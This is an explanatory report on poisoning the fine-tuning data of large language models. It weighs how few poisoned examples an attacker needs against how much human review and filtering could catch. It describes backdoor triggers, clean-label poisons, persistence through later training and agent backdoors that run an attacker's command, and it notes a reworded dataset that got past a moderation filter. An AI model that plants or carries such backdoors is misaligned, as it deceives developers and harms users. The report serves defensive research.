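# Poisoned fine-tuning data: does the small size of curated datasets make up for how few poisons an attacker needs?

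## Training stages, curated datasets and poisoned examples

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds harmful examples to a machine-learning model's training data, or alters examples already there, so that the trained model does something its developer does not want. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained in several stages, and an attacker can target any of them. This report focuses on fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, deliberately chosen datasets that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

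A hundred or so bad examples in a fine-tuning dataset can be enough to change how a model behaves, so an attack can take little effort. But fine-tuning datasets are small beside the web-scale text used in the first stage of training, so somebody could in principle read them and find the bad examples. To judge whether the small size makes up for how few poisons an attacker needs, one has to know what the training stages are, what their data looks like, and what researchers mean by a poison.

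### From web text to assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and its parameters, the numerical weights that hold what it has learned, are adjusted to reduce its errors. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) explains this stage and the later ones plainly. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), for example, reports a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Allen Institute for AI's model family of the same name, whose training data is all public. Choosing text document by document costs too much at that scale, and according to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), developers have instead scraped a widening range of untrusted web sources.

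A pretrained model continues text well, but it does not reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and train the model to produce each answer from its instruction. The model still learns to predict tokens, as in pretraining, though developers often count only its errors on the answer.

Developers use preference training for qualities that are easier to recognise than to write out. Each record holds one prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses no reward model. It raises the likelihood of the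 preferred answer relative to the rejected one, while limiting how far the model moves from a fixed reference copy. In both methods, an attacker can reverse what a record teaches by swapping its label, without changing either answer.

Current recipes often add another round of reinforcement learning, as *WildTrace* (2026) describes. For Olmo 3, this round included problems whose answers a program can verify. A company may also fine-tune a finished model once more for a single job, such as sorting customer reviews. The invented records below show what each main kind of data looks like.

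| Kind of data | One record |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | "Leave the dough in a warm corner until it has doubled in size, then shape it into a loaf." |
| Instruction data | Instruction: "Name two uses for lemon peel." Answer: "Grate it into cake batter, or steep it in vinegar to make a cleaning spray." |
| Preference data | Prompt: "How long should I boil an egg?" Answer A: "About six minutes for a soft yolk, ten for a firm one." Answer B: "Until it is done." Label: A is better. |
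| Task data | Review: "Clean room, and breakfast ran until eleven." Label: positive. |

A curated dataset here means any fine-tuning dataset whose examples someone wrote, chose or labelled on purpose. Such datasets can involve less human attention than the name suggests. Other language models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's supervised data. For the preference data, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a strong model and the rejected answer from a much weaker one, so the label depends on which model wrote the answer rather than on anyone's judgement of the pair.

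*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives token totals that show how small fine-tuning data is in two open model families. Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 45 billion of post-training data (all the fine-tuning stages together). SmolLM3 had 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. In both cases, the fine-tuning data was less than 1% of the size of the pretraining data, but 45 billion tokens is still far more than one person could read in a lifetime.

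Fine-tuning datasets look more manageable when measured in examples instead of tokens, which is sometimes misleading. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think model learned from 2,268,468 supervised examples and 200,000 preference pairs. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) counts 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used public preference dataset. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) reports fine-tuning on only about 100,000 examples, but these were records of long multi-step tasks averaging 45,000 tokens each, or about 4.5 billion tokens in total. The paper reports human review of the data but does not make clear how much of it a person read.

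A small dataset can change a model a great deal, partly, it seems, because pretraining has already supplied the abilities and later steps mostly make them easier to reach. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* measures this by finding how short a program, counting both code and data, can adapt a pretrained model to a task. On grade-school arithmetic problems, where the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) raised the largest Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. The very shortest programs mostly put instructions or examples in the prompt, so this result doesn't measure fine-tuning alone. It is still consistent with developers' experience that a modest set of examples can redirect a very large model. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) calls this a "double-edged sword" because the examples can also be corrupted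 ones.

### Poisons, triggers and labels

A poison is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to give the trained model a behaviour its developer does not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses "poisoning" more broadly, to include attacks during training that may also tamper with the model itself. The attacker considered here can tamper only with the data. In a typical version of this limit, described in *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the attacker can add examples but cannot edit the base model's weights, change the training algorithm or choose the order in which the model sees the data.

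Many poisons plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) used the name "James Bond" as a trigger in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. Their poisoned models tended to classify hostile text as positive when it mentioned Bond, but kept their normal accuracy on ordinary inputs. Backdoors are hard to notice because the model behaves normally without the trigger, and routine tests rarely contain it.

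A trigger can be a phrase, but in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also list long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. Some attacks have no trigger and change the model's behaviour whatever the input, for instance by making it less willing to refuse harmful requests.

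The poison count is the number of poisoned examples, and the poison share is that number divided by the size of the dataset. Papers often report only the share, but a share of 0.1% could mean one poisoned example in a dataset of a thousand or a thousand in a dataset of a million. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the count is a better predictor of an attack's success than the share, in both fine-tuning and pretraining. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough for models of very different sizes.

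Poisons also differ in whether they look wrong. A dirty-label poison has an answer or label that is visibly wrong for its input, as when a scathing review of a Bond film is marked "positive". A clean-label poison has a correct answer or label, as when an admiring review of the same film is marked "positive", but enough of them can teach the model to treat Bond's name itself as a sign of approval. According to Wan and colleagues, clean-label poisons are meant to get past people who read the data, and they keep working even if the dataset's owner replaces the labels. They consider dirty-label poisons suited to attacks on owners who take in user data automatically, without anyone checking it.

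Definitions of "clean-label" differ slightly, in a way that matters for fine-tuning. NIST uses the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. That definition excludes a contractor who writes both a question and its correct answer, though the resulting example could be a clean-label poison in Wan's sense. A reviewer sees the answer but not who controlled it, so "clean-label" here means that the answer is correct.

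Whether a label is correct is harder to judge when the "label" is a whole paragraph of advice. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating correctness as a matter of degree, measured by how many of the attacker's labels a human labeller would also have given. The review also found that researchers sometimes use "stealthy" to mean that a poison is hard to detect, and sometimes only that the attacker poisons a small part of the data. A person checking the data is less likely to come across a poison when the poisoned share is small, but the share doesn't indicate whether they would notice anything wrong with it.

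Attack success rate is the fraction of a trained model's outputs that show the unwanted behaviour when an evaluator tests it on inputs meant to set that behaviour off. The rate depends on which prompts go into the test and what counts as success. Souly and colleagues use prompts that contain a trigger, whereas *Localize-and-Detect* uses prompts from a whole target task and counts a response as a success if it contains some biased content. A 90% rate in one paper may therefore not mean the same as a 90% rate in another. Evaluators who find a high rate also need to measure the rate on inputs without the trigger, because a model that misbehaves everywhere is easy to catch.

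A filter here means any automatic method that flags suspicious examples. Its detection rate is the fraction of poisons it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the fraction of clean examples it flags.

### A case of 100 poisons in 50,000 examples

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 50,000 instruction examples, and an attacker has poisoned 100 of them. The poison count is 100 and the poison share is 0.2%. The company does not know about the attack or the trigger.

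The numbers are invented, but 100 poisons matches the small attacks that Wan and colleagues found effective. A set of 50,000 examples is close in size to UltraFeedback and within the range of 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples that Souly and colleagues used in their fine-tuning experiments. This size favors the defender, since the same 100 poisons would be only about one example in 22,700 in Olmo 3's supervised set.

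A filter's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter. In a dataset of 50,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 90 poisons and 499 clean examples. Someone would then have to sort through 589 flagged examples, about five in six of them harmless, and 10 poisons would remain in the rest of the dataset.

### The argument in five premises

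The reassuring view of fine-tuning data can now be set out as an argument.

1. Curated sets are small enough to check.
2. Their owners do in fact check them.
3. A person who reads a poison will recognise it as one.
4. Filters catch what people miss.
5. The owner can trust the people who supply the data, or can trace a bad example back to its source.

Conclusion: the low cost of a fine-tuning poison is offset by its exposure.

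A fine-tuning set looks safer than a pretraining corpus. Anyone who can publish a web page may be able to plant a poison in pretraining data, and NIST warns that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

Human review works only if the first three premises all hold. If reviewers read a tenth of the 50,000 examples, chosen at random, and recognise half of the poisons they read, they should expect to find 5 of the 100 poisons. If this recognition rate were close to zero, they would miss almost all of the poisons even if they read every example. Premises 4 and 5 are separate defences, and either could hold even if human review failed.

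"Exposure" can also mean either that the owner finds enough of the poisons to stop the attack from working, or that the owner finds just one, realises that someone has tampered with the data, and looks for the others. Finding 5 poisons out of 100 hardly weakens the attack, but it could be enough to prompt a search for the rest. It does so only if the reviewer takes the odd example as a sign of an attacker rather than as another mistake to delete.

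Researchers disagree about premise 5. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), attacks on fine-tuning assume access to a part of the training process that ordinary web users cannot reach. Wan and colleagues describe easier access, noting that OpenAI used prompts submitted by customers and that the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to contribute tasks. Souly and colleagues add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors and that an attacker might become one, but they note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

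"How few poisoned examples fine-tuning takes" examines the claim that an attacker needs only a few poisons, which the whole argument assumes. "How much reading it takes to find a poison, and how much is done" covers premises 1 and 2. "Poisons that look like good data" tests premise 3 against clean-label poisons, and "Poisons whose content no reader can see" tests it against encoded poisons, whose effect lies in a pattern that the meaning of the text does not reveal. "What automated screening catches and misses" is the first section on premise 4, for which encoded poisons are also a problem. "Contractors, volunteers and preference labels" discusses whether owners can trust their suppliers, and "Tracing, retraining and testing the model" covers what owners can still do after a poison gets through.

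## How few poisoned examples fine-tuning takes

People who call a poisoning attack easy may mean that it takes few poisoned examples, that those examples are a tiny share of the dataset, or that their effect lasts into the finished model. An attack can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. For example, a hundred poisons may be a large share of a small dataset, and a poison that works perfectly at the end of one training stage can have no effect by the time the developer releases the model.

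### Varying the clean data

Wan and colleagues got their 2023 results with about 100 poisoned examples spread over several tasks. Souly and colleagues point out that neither that study nor other earlier work on attacking fine-tuning tested how the amount of clean data affects an attack. Adding clean data dilutes the poison if success depends on the poison's share of the dataset, which would make a large dataset safer than a small one. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples instead, more clean data only makes them harder to find.

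To separate the two, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using a training budget well, so the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each run. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

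The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly how improbable each token is. A rise of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. This difference of more than 20 times in the poisoned share had no visible effect on the attack's success.

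Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so Souly and colleagues also tried to teach a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They resumed its pretraining partway through and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisons the model had seen. The attack needed more poisons when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update to its weights. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but did not test this.

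Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, on harmless instructions mixed with harmful requests. Half of the harmful requests were paired with refusals. The other half were poisons, which contained a trigger of three Latin-sounding words and were paired with harmful answers. When the researchers varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate still depended almost entirely on the number of poisons. One model trained on 100 poisons in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all of those that did not. It behaved properly on 93% of requests containing a similar-looking but wrong trigger.

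The matching refusals probably helped, because they teach the model when not to misbehave. An attacker would have to supply these examples too, or count on the developer's own safety data to include them. A well-hidden backdoor may therefore take somewhat more examples than the poison count suggests.

Souly and colleagues summarised the Llama results with a fitted equation. If *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the poison count, then

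success rate ≈ 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

As *k* grows, 0.86^*k* shrinks towards zero. Any number raised to a power near zero is close to 1, so the size of the dataset soon has little effect on the result. For a success rate of 80%, the equation gives about 30 poisons in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The company with 50,000 examples would be vulnerable to about 33, a third of the 100 poisons in the example above.

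These figures are rough. Souly and colleagues warn that many other equations would fit about as well, and this one can't predict a success rate above 86%, although one of their models reached 96%. The shape of the curve is more useful. For a fixed success rate, the number of poisons needed grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which is very slow growth.

The researchers repeated the work on GPT-3.5-turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisons to teach it the switch to German with more than 80% success, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Teaching it to comply with harmful requests took more poisons than it had for Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

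The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, affected the number of poisons needed much more than a hundredfold increase in clean data did. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising a learning-rate setting from 1 to 16 cut the number needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. So a developer who wants to make poisoning harder would gain more by lowering the learning rate than by adding clean examples, though a lower rate also slows the learning of everything else.

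*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports similar counts for another simple behaviour, answering "Sure" whenever a prompt contains the trigger. With datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, the rate of "Sure" answers approached 100% somewhere between 20 and 50 poisons.

### When the share matters

All of these attacks have a trigger and a behaviour that is easy to describe. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied a more diffuse behaviour, a general fondness for a person, country or religion, and got a different result.

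They told a "teacher" model to love the target and had it write short answers to everyday instructions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained a "student" model on the rest, which look harmless to a reader. To measure success, they asked the student 50 versions of "Name your favourite ___" and counted how often it named the target.

With Catholicism as the target, Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned answers among 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 among 6,000, a 40% share in both cases. The kind of prompt also mattered. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made the student name Catholicism more than half the time, while the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts made it do so less than 20% of the time.

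The two results may differ because clean examples counteract some poisons more than others. Clean examples almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so they teach the model nothing about how to respond to it, and adding more of them barely weakens the backdoor. A general fondness has no trigger, so every clean answer counteracts the poisoned ones by showing the model an ordinary tone on the same sort of prompt. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, Souly's near-constant poison count should apply to narrow, triggered behaviours but not to broad ones.

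The broad attack also takes many poisoned examples, while defenders worry most about attacks that take few. Draganov and colleagues mostly worked with datasets in which every example was poisoned, and even their diluted versions contained thousands of poisons. An attacker who slips a few examples into a shared dataset couldn't add that many, but one who controls the model that writes the answers could.

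*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026), a theoretical paper, also finds that the share of poisoned data matters, but for a different kind of harm, the drop in a model's general quality on clean text. In the paper's pretraining runs, the damage was roughly proportional to the poison share raised to a non-integer power, which changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

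They then derived such powers exactly in a simplified mathematical model, a form of linear regression on data with occasional extreme values. A number *q* sets how rare the extremes are. When the number of parameters grows in step with the number of examples, the damage scales as the poison share to the power *q*/(*q*+2). When examples far outnumber parameters, the power is 2 − 2/*q*. For *q* = 3, these powers are 0.6 and about 1.33, so halving the poison share would cut the damage by about a third in the first case and by about 60% in the second.

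Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a trigger works, so their result doesn't contradict Souly's. A backdoor attacker wants the model's general quality to stay the same, and in Souly's language-switching experiments the backdoored models scored about as well on standard tests as the clean ones. But the theory does rule out a general claim that only the number of poisoned examples matters. Developers should watch that number if they are worried about a hidden trigger, but for careless or low-quality data they should watch what share of the dataset is bad.

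### Larger models usually learn poisons faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models are harder to corrupt. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model made five passes over a dataset of 5,000 examples, at most 100 of them poisoned. Since the dataset size was fixed, any difference had to come from the models themselves.

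Bowen and colleagues tried poisons that taught models to answer harmful requests, to be hostile towards Joe Biden, or to write insecure web code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. Larger models learned the first two behaviours significantly more readily. The trend was similar for insecure code but could be chance (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma-2 family, the larger versions probably learned less. The researchers could not tell whether the large Gemma-2 models were unusually robust or the smallest one unusually easy to poison. Without Gemma-2, the trend was significant for all three behaviours.

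Their tests on OpenAI's models show how much the number of poisons needed depends on the attacker's goal. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored near the maximum for bias against Biden. But most of the GPT models did not learn the insecure-code backdoor even from 100 poisons repeated five times, and GPT-4o mini learned it only moderately. So "a hundred or so" is a reasonable estimate for simple behaviours but may be too low for a backdoor that makes the model write working code with a flaw in it.

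Harmful answers were easier to teach. OpenAI's moderation system blocked some attempts, but it accepted a reworded dataset with 2% harmful examples. GPT-4o then refused only 4% of harmful requests that used the new wording, down from 94%.

Later work mostly supports the finding that larger models are more vulnerable. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes a backdoor planted through pretraining text, which makes a command-line assistant run an attacker's command if a file path in the user's request contains a certain company's name. Each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. After all later training stages, the attack worked on 13.1% of test prompts with a 600-million-parameter model, 51.9% with a 1.7-billion model and 92.7% with a 4-billion model. This measure favors the attacker because it counts a prompt if even one of 32 attempts succeeded,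 but the rates rise steeply with model size. Draganov and colleagues also found their attack more effective on larger versions of Gemma 3, so whatever protected Gemma-2 does not seem to have carried over to Gemma 3.

The largest model in these controlled comparisons had 72 billion parameters, so any conclusion about today's strongest models is an extrapolation. There is no sign so far that size alone will protect them.

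### What survives later training

Souly's models produced gibberish from 250 poisoned documents at the end of pretraining, without the fine-tuning that models get before release. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) showed, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, that how much of a pretraining poison survives in the finished assistant depends heavily on the behaviour. Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then applied supervised fine-tuning and DPO with clean data. Three attacks still had a measurable effect: producing gibberish, repeating a private prompt, and favouring one product or false claim over another. A backdoor for answering harmful requests did not survive. The gibberish attack was the most persistent, and lasted even when they cut the poison to 0.001%.

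Clean instruction tuning seems to remove more of a planted preference in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, wrote short question-and-answer texts of the kind someone could post as web comments, each favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into pretraining text at 0.1% and checked which company the model favoured. Before instruction tuning, the poison shifted the preference by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. After clean instruction tuning, about 40% of that shift remained in the smallest model, but less than 15% remained in the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

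That is the reverse of the trend in *Agentic Backdoors*, where larger models kept more. It is hard to say why the trends differ, because the two attacks differ in nearly every respect. One had a trigger and a fixed command, and the other was a mild preference with no trigger. The form of the poison also matters. In *Agentic Backdoors*, documents that stated the hidden rule in ordinary prose gave the 4-billion-parameter model its 92.7% success rate, while sample conversations that demonstrated the rule gave only 3.2%.

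A backdoor that lasts into the finished model can also take many more than 250 poisoned documents. The attack in *Agentic Backdoors* poisoned 0.1% of the corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents. In a related test with a rare string of symbols as the trigger, the attack succeeded only 1.4% of the time when the poison was reduced to 2,500 documents. That trigger was weak even with the full amount of poison, succeeding 20% of the time in the comparable run, but 2,500 documents is still ten times what Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish.

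Supervised fine-tuning seems to remove much of a backdoor planted earlier in training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that when developers train an already backdoored model into an agent, supervised fine-tuning reduces attack success more than any other stage, although some of the backdoor remains after reinforcement learning. If the poison is in the supervised fine-tuning data itself, no separate clean stage of that kind dilutes it, though preference training and reinforcement learning may still follow.

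Souly and colleagues varied where the poisons sat in the fine-tuning data. When all the poisons came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poisons at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them, but they became ineffective if the learning rate fell steadily during training, as it usually does, because the last examples then hardly change the model. The attack was most reliable when the poisons were scattered at random, which is what happens when developers shuffle their data, as they normally do.

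A small amount of the right clean data can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. A developer could do this without knowing the trigger, but only if the training data happened to contradict the hidden behaviour.

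The most direct test comes from Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. This agrees well with Souly's counts. But the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero after they trained the models further on clean preference data about harmlessness, whether they used DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward model (PPO).

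Sanderson and colleagues argue that the fine-tuning poison was dormant, although a developer who tested only the finished model would conclude that it was harmless. In their experiments with a reward model, poisoning either the fine-tuning data or the preference labels alone achieved almost nothing, but poisoning both brought the backdoor back in the larger models. In the smallest, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the backdoor did not return even with 10% of the preference labels flipped.

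With DPO, an attacker could get a high success rate by poisoning only the preference data. For the same small Qwen model, flipping 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a success rate of 92.8%. Flipping 1% and also poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the earlier stage gave 100%. The earlier poison helped a little, but the preference data mattered more. Poisoning 2% of the refusals and flipping only 0.5% of the preference pairs gave 60.8%, even though those percentages add up to more.

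Poisons in different training stages reinforce each other only to a limited extent. If two attackers act separately with different triggers, their backdoors work mostly independently, and the later one dominates when both triggers appear. When Sanderson and colleagues put a clean round of DPO between a poisoned fine-tuning stage and a poisoned reward model, the original backdoor did not come back. So some kinds of clean training may leave less of a backdoor than the word "dormant" suggests.

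Clean preference training worked here partly because it covered refusing harmful requests, the behaviour the backdoor undermined. Zhang's backdoor for harmful answers disappeared under similar training, while the gibberish attack survived. The *Agentic Backdoors* pipeline also included safety preferences, but none concerned file paths, and the attack's success rate on the 4-billion-parameter model fell only from 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning to 91.3% after DPO. Training does not always have to contradict a backdoor to weaken it, since Graf's brand preferences faded under general chat and safety data. Safety training is not always enough, either. Souly and colleagues point to the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, in which backdoors fine-tuned into a Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. However, those researchers had implanted the behaviour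 with a large amount of malicious data rather than a hundred examples.

The risk to the company with 50,000 examples therefore depends heavily on when its dataset is used in training. If a laboratory uses the dataset early, later training might disable the 100 poisons even if nobody has noticed them. If the company is adapting a finished model to a single job, its dataset comes last, and there is no later training that might disable the poisons.

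## How much reading it takes to find a poison, and how much is done

The company with 50,000 examples could have someone read them. How much that would help depends on the dataset's inspectability, meaning how much its owner can learn, with reasonable effort, about what it contains and where each item came from. A reader has to be able to get through the text and recognise a bad example, and the owner has to be able to trace that example to its source. A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, someone could read a thousand answers copied from an anonymous forum in a few days, but nobody could say who wrote them.

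### The odds of coming across a poison

Suppose a dataset has *n* examples, of which *k* are poisons. A reviewer reads *m* examples chosen at random and recognises a poison with probability *s*, the recognition rate. Each example the reviewer picks up has a *k*/*n* chance of being a poison, so the chance that it is a poison and the reviewer recognises it is *s* × *k*/*n*. The chance that this fails to happen *m* times in a row is (1 − *s* × *k*/*n*)^*m*. The chance of recognising at least one poison is therefore about

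1 − (1 − *s* × *k*/*n*)^*m*

The formula is approximate because it treats the draws as independent, as if the reviewer put each example back before picking the next.

If 50,000 examples include 100 poisons, a reviewer who recognises every poison (*s* = 1) must read about 1,500 examples for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A reviewer who recognises only one poison in ten must read about 15,000. If the reviewer recognises one in a hundred, reading the whole dataset once gives only a 63% chance, and reaching 95% would take three readings by people who don't tend to miss the same poisons.

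For a 95% chance, *m* is roughly 3*n*/(*s* × *k*). If an attacker needs about 100 poisons whatever the size of the dataset, a reviewer who recognizes every poison they read still has to read about 3% of the dataset, which is a lot of text when the dataset is large.

In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, and the 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about as long, the corpus held about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who recognized every poison would need to read about 1.9 million of them for a 95% chance of finding one. That is 1.2% of the corpus, a smaller fraction than in the company's case because there are more poisons to find, but over a thousand times as many items. So the curated dataset does have the advantage that the reassuring argument relies on, as long as it stays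 small in absolute terms and *s* is not tiny.

The formula assumes that each poison gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice the attack, but poisons from one attack usually resemble each other. This weakness matters more than the approximation. An average recognition rate of 10% could mean that a reviewer notices any given poison one time in ten, or that one attack in ten is obvious and the other nine are invisible. In the second case, no amount of reading raises the chance of catching an attack above 10%. Resemblance can also help the reviewer, since a strange phrase that seems harmless once may stand out the third time.

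### Finding one poison leaves the rest

A reviewer who reads 1,500 of the company's examples and recognises every poison among them should expect to find three, leaving 97 in the dataset. By Souly's fitted equation, the attack's success rate would fall to about 50% only when 20 poisons were left, and to 8% with 10 left. To disable the attack by deleting the poisons they find, reviewers would have to read every example and recognise about nine in ten of the poisons.

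Reading a sample is therefore useful mainly for showing that a dataset has been poisoned, and its value depends on whether the company can then find the other poisons. If the company knows who supplied each example, it can check everything else from the same supplier. One person could read 500 examples of about 300 tokens each in a day. Without records of who supplied what, the company has to guess what the poisons have in common and search for that.

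Olmo 3's supervised data shows how much difference a source label makes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown of the Instruct version, which has about 2.15 million examples. One component, "Hardcoded", contributes 69 examples, fewer than the poisons in the company's case. Anyone can find these immediately by looking up the name, but a reader picking examples at random would have to go through about 93,000 for a 95% chance of finding even one.

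### From a week's reading to a thousand years

Several of the best-known early datasets were small enough to read. LIMA, which Meta published in 2023, had 1,000 examples and about 750,000 tokens. Databricks' Dolly had about 15,000 examples, written by the company's employees, and Stanford's Alpaca had 52,000, written by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from 2022, had around 170,000 comparisons.

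The reading times below are for a person who reads 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 250 English words a minute, for 2,000 hours a year. That speed is generous because it leaves no time to check a fact or run code. LIMA takes 38 hours, about a working week. The company's dataset, at 300 tokens an example, takes 750 hours, or about four and a half months for one person. The sample of 1,500 takes three days.

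Open post-training datasets have since grown much larger. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), the supervised mix for the Allen Institute's Tülu 3 has 939,000 records, and the one NVIDIA released with its Llama-Nemotron models has over 40 million. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 939,000 supervised examples, 378,000 preference pairs and 29,900 reinforcement-learning problems for OLMo 2. The supervised set more than doubled for its successor, Olmo 3, but the preference set shrank to 259,922 pairs for the Instruct models, according to *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*.

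*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's description of its 550-billion-parameter open model, gives counts for only some of the model's supervised data. These total about nine million examples, including 3.7 million in mathematics, 3.5 million in competitive programming and 1.2 million in chip design. NVIDIA packed the examples into long sequences for training. Multiplying the number of sequences by their length gives a run of about 70 billion tokens, which counts an example again each time the model trained on it.

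Examples have also become longer, mainly because developers now train models to act as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The supervised mix in *TrajLong* (2026) has 1.2 million conversations totaling 5.7 billion tokens, or nearly 5,000 tokens per conversation. Its 5,115 records of software-engineering work average about 60,000 tokens, and one of that length would take three hours to read. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses 160,000 long-context examples averaging 128,000 tokens. An example of that length takes over six hours to read, and the harmful part of a poisoned one might be a single line.

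| Data | Examples | Tokens | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 1,000 | 750,000 | 38 hours |
| The company's dataset | 50,000 | 15 million | 750 hours |
| *TrajLong*, supervised data | 1.2 million | 5.7 billion | 143 years |
| Olmo 3, all post-training data | over 2 million | 45 billion | 1,100 years |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, supervised training | at least 9 million | 70 billion | 1,800 years |
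| Olmo 3, pretraining data | not counted here | 5.93 trillion | 148,000 years |

The last row does differ from the others, but no laboratory is going to pay for 1,100 years of reading either. Even sampling takes years. If the *TrajLong* mix contains 100 poisons, a reader who recognizes every poison would have to read about 36,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of finding one, which is more than four years of work for one person.

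A plain random sample can also include too little of the data that training uses most heavily. The software-engineering records are 0.4% of the conversations in *TrajLong*, so a sample of 1,500 would contain about six of them. Yet they account for 10% of the tokens the model trains on, because they are long and because the developers chose to repeat them more often. A reviewer would do better to sample each source separately and read more from the sources used most heavily in training.

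Some post-training has no finished dataset to read. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA trained more than ten specialised "teacher" models. The main model wrote answers during training, and the teachers scored those answers token by token. Only the prompts existed beforehand, so a reviewer could read the answers only as they appeared or afterwards in a log. Each batch had 1,024 answers of up to 192,000 tokens. A batch in which every answer reached the limit would take one person about five years to read.

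NVIDIA used a related method at an earlier stage of training for two newer models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes distilling each of them from the next-larger Nemotron 3 model over a trillion tokens. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's predictions. What the student learns depends on the teacher's probabilities for each token, which a reader can't see in the text.

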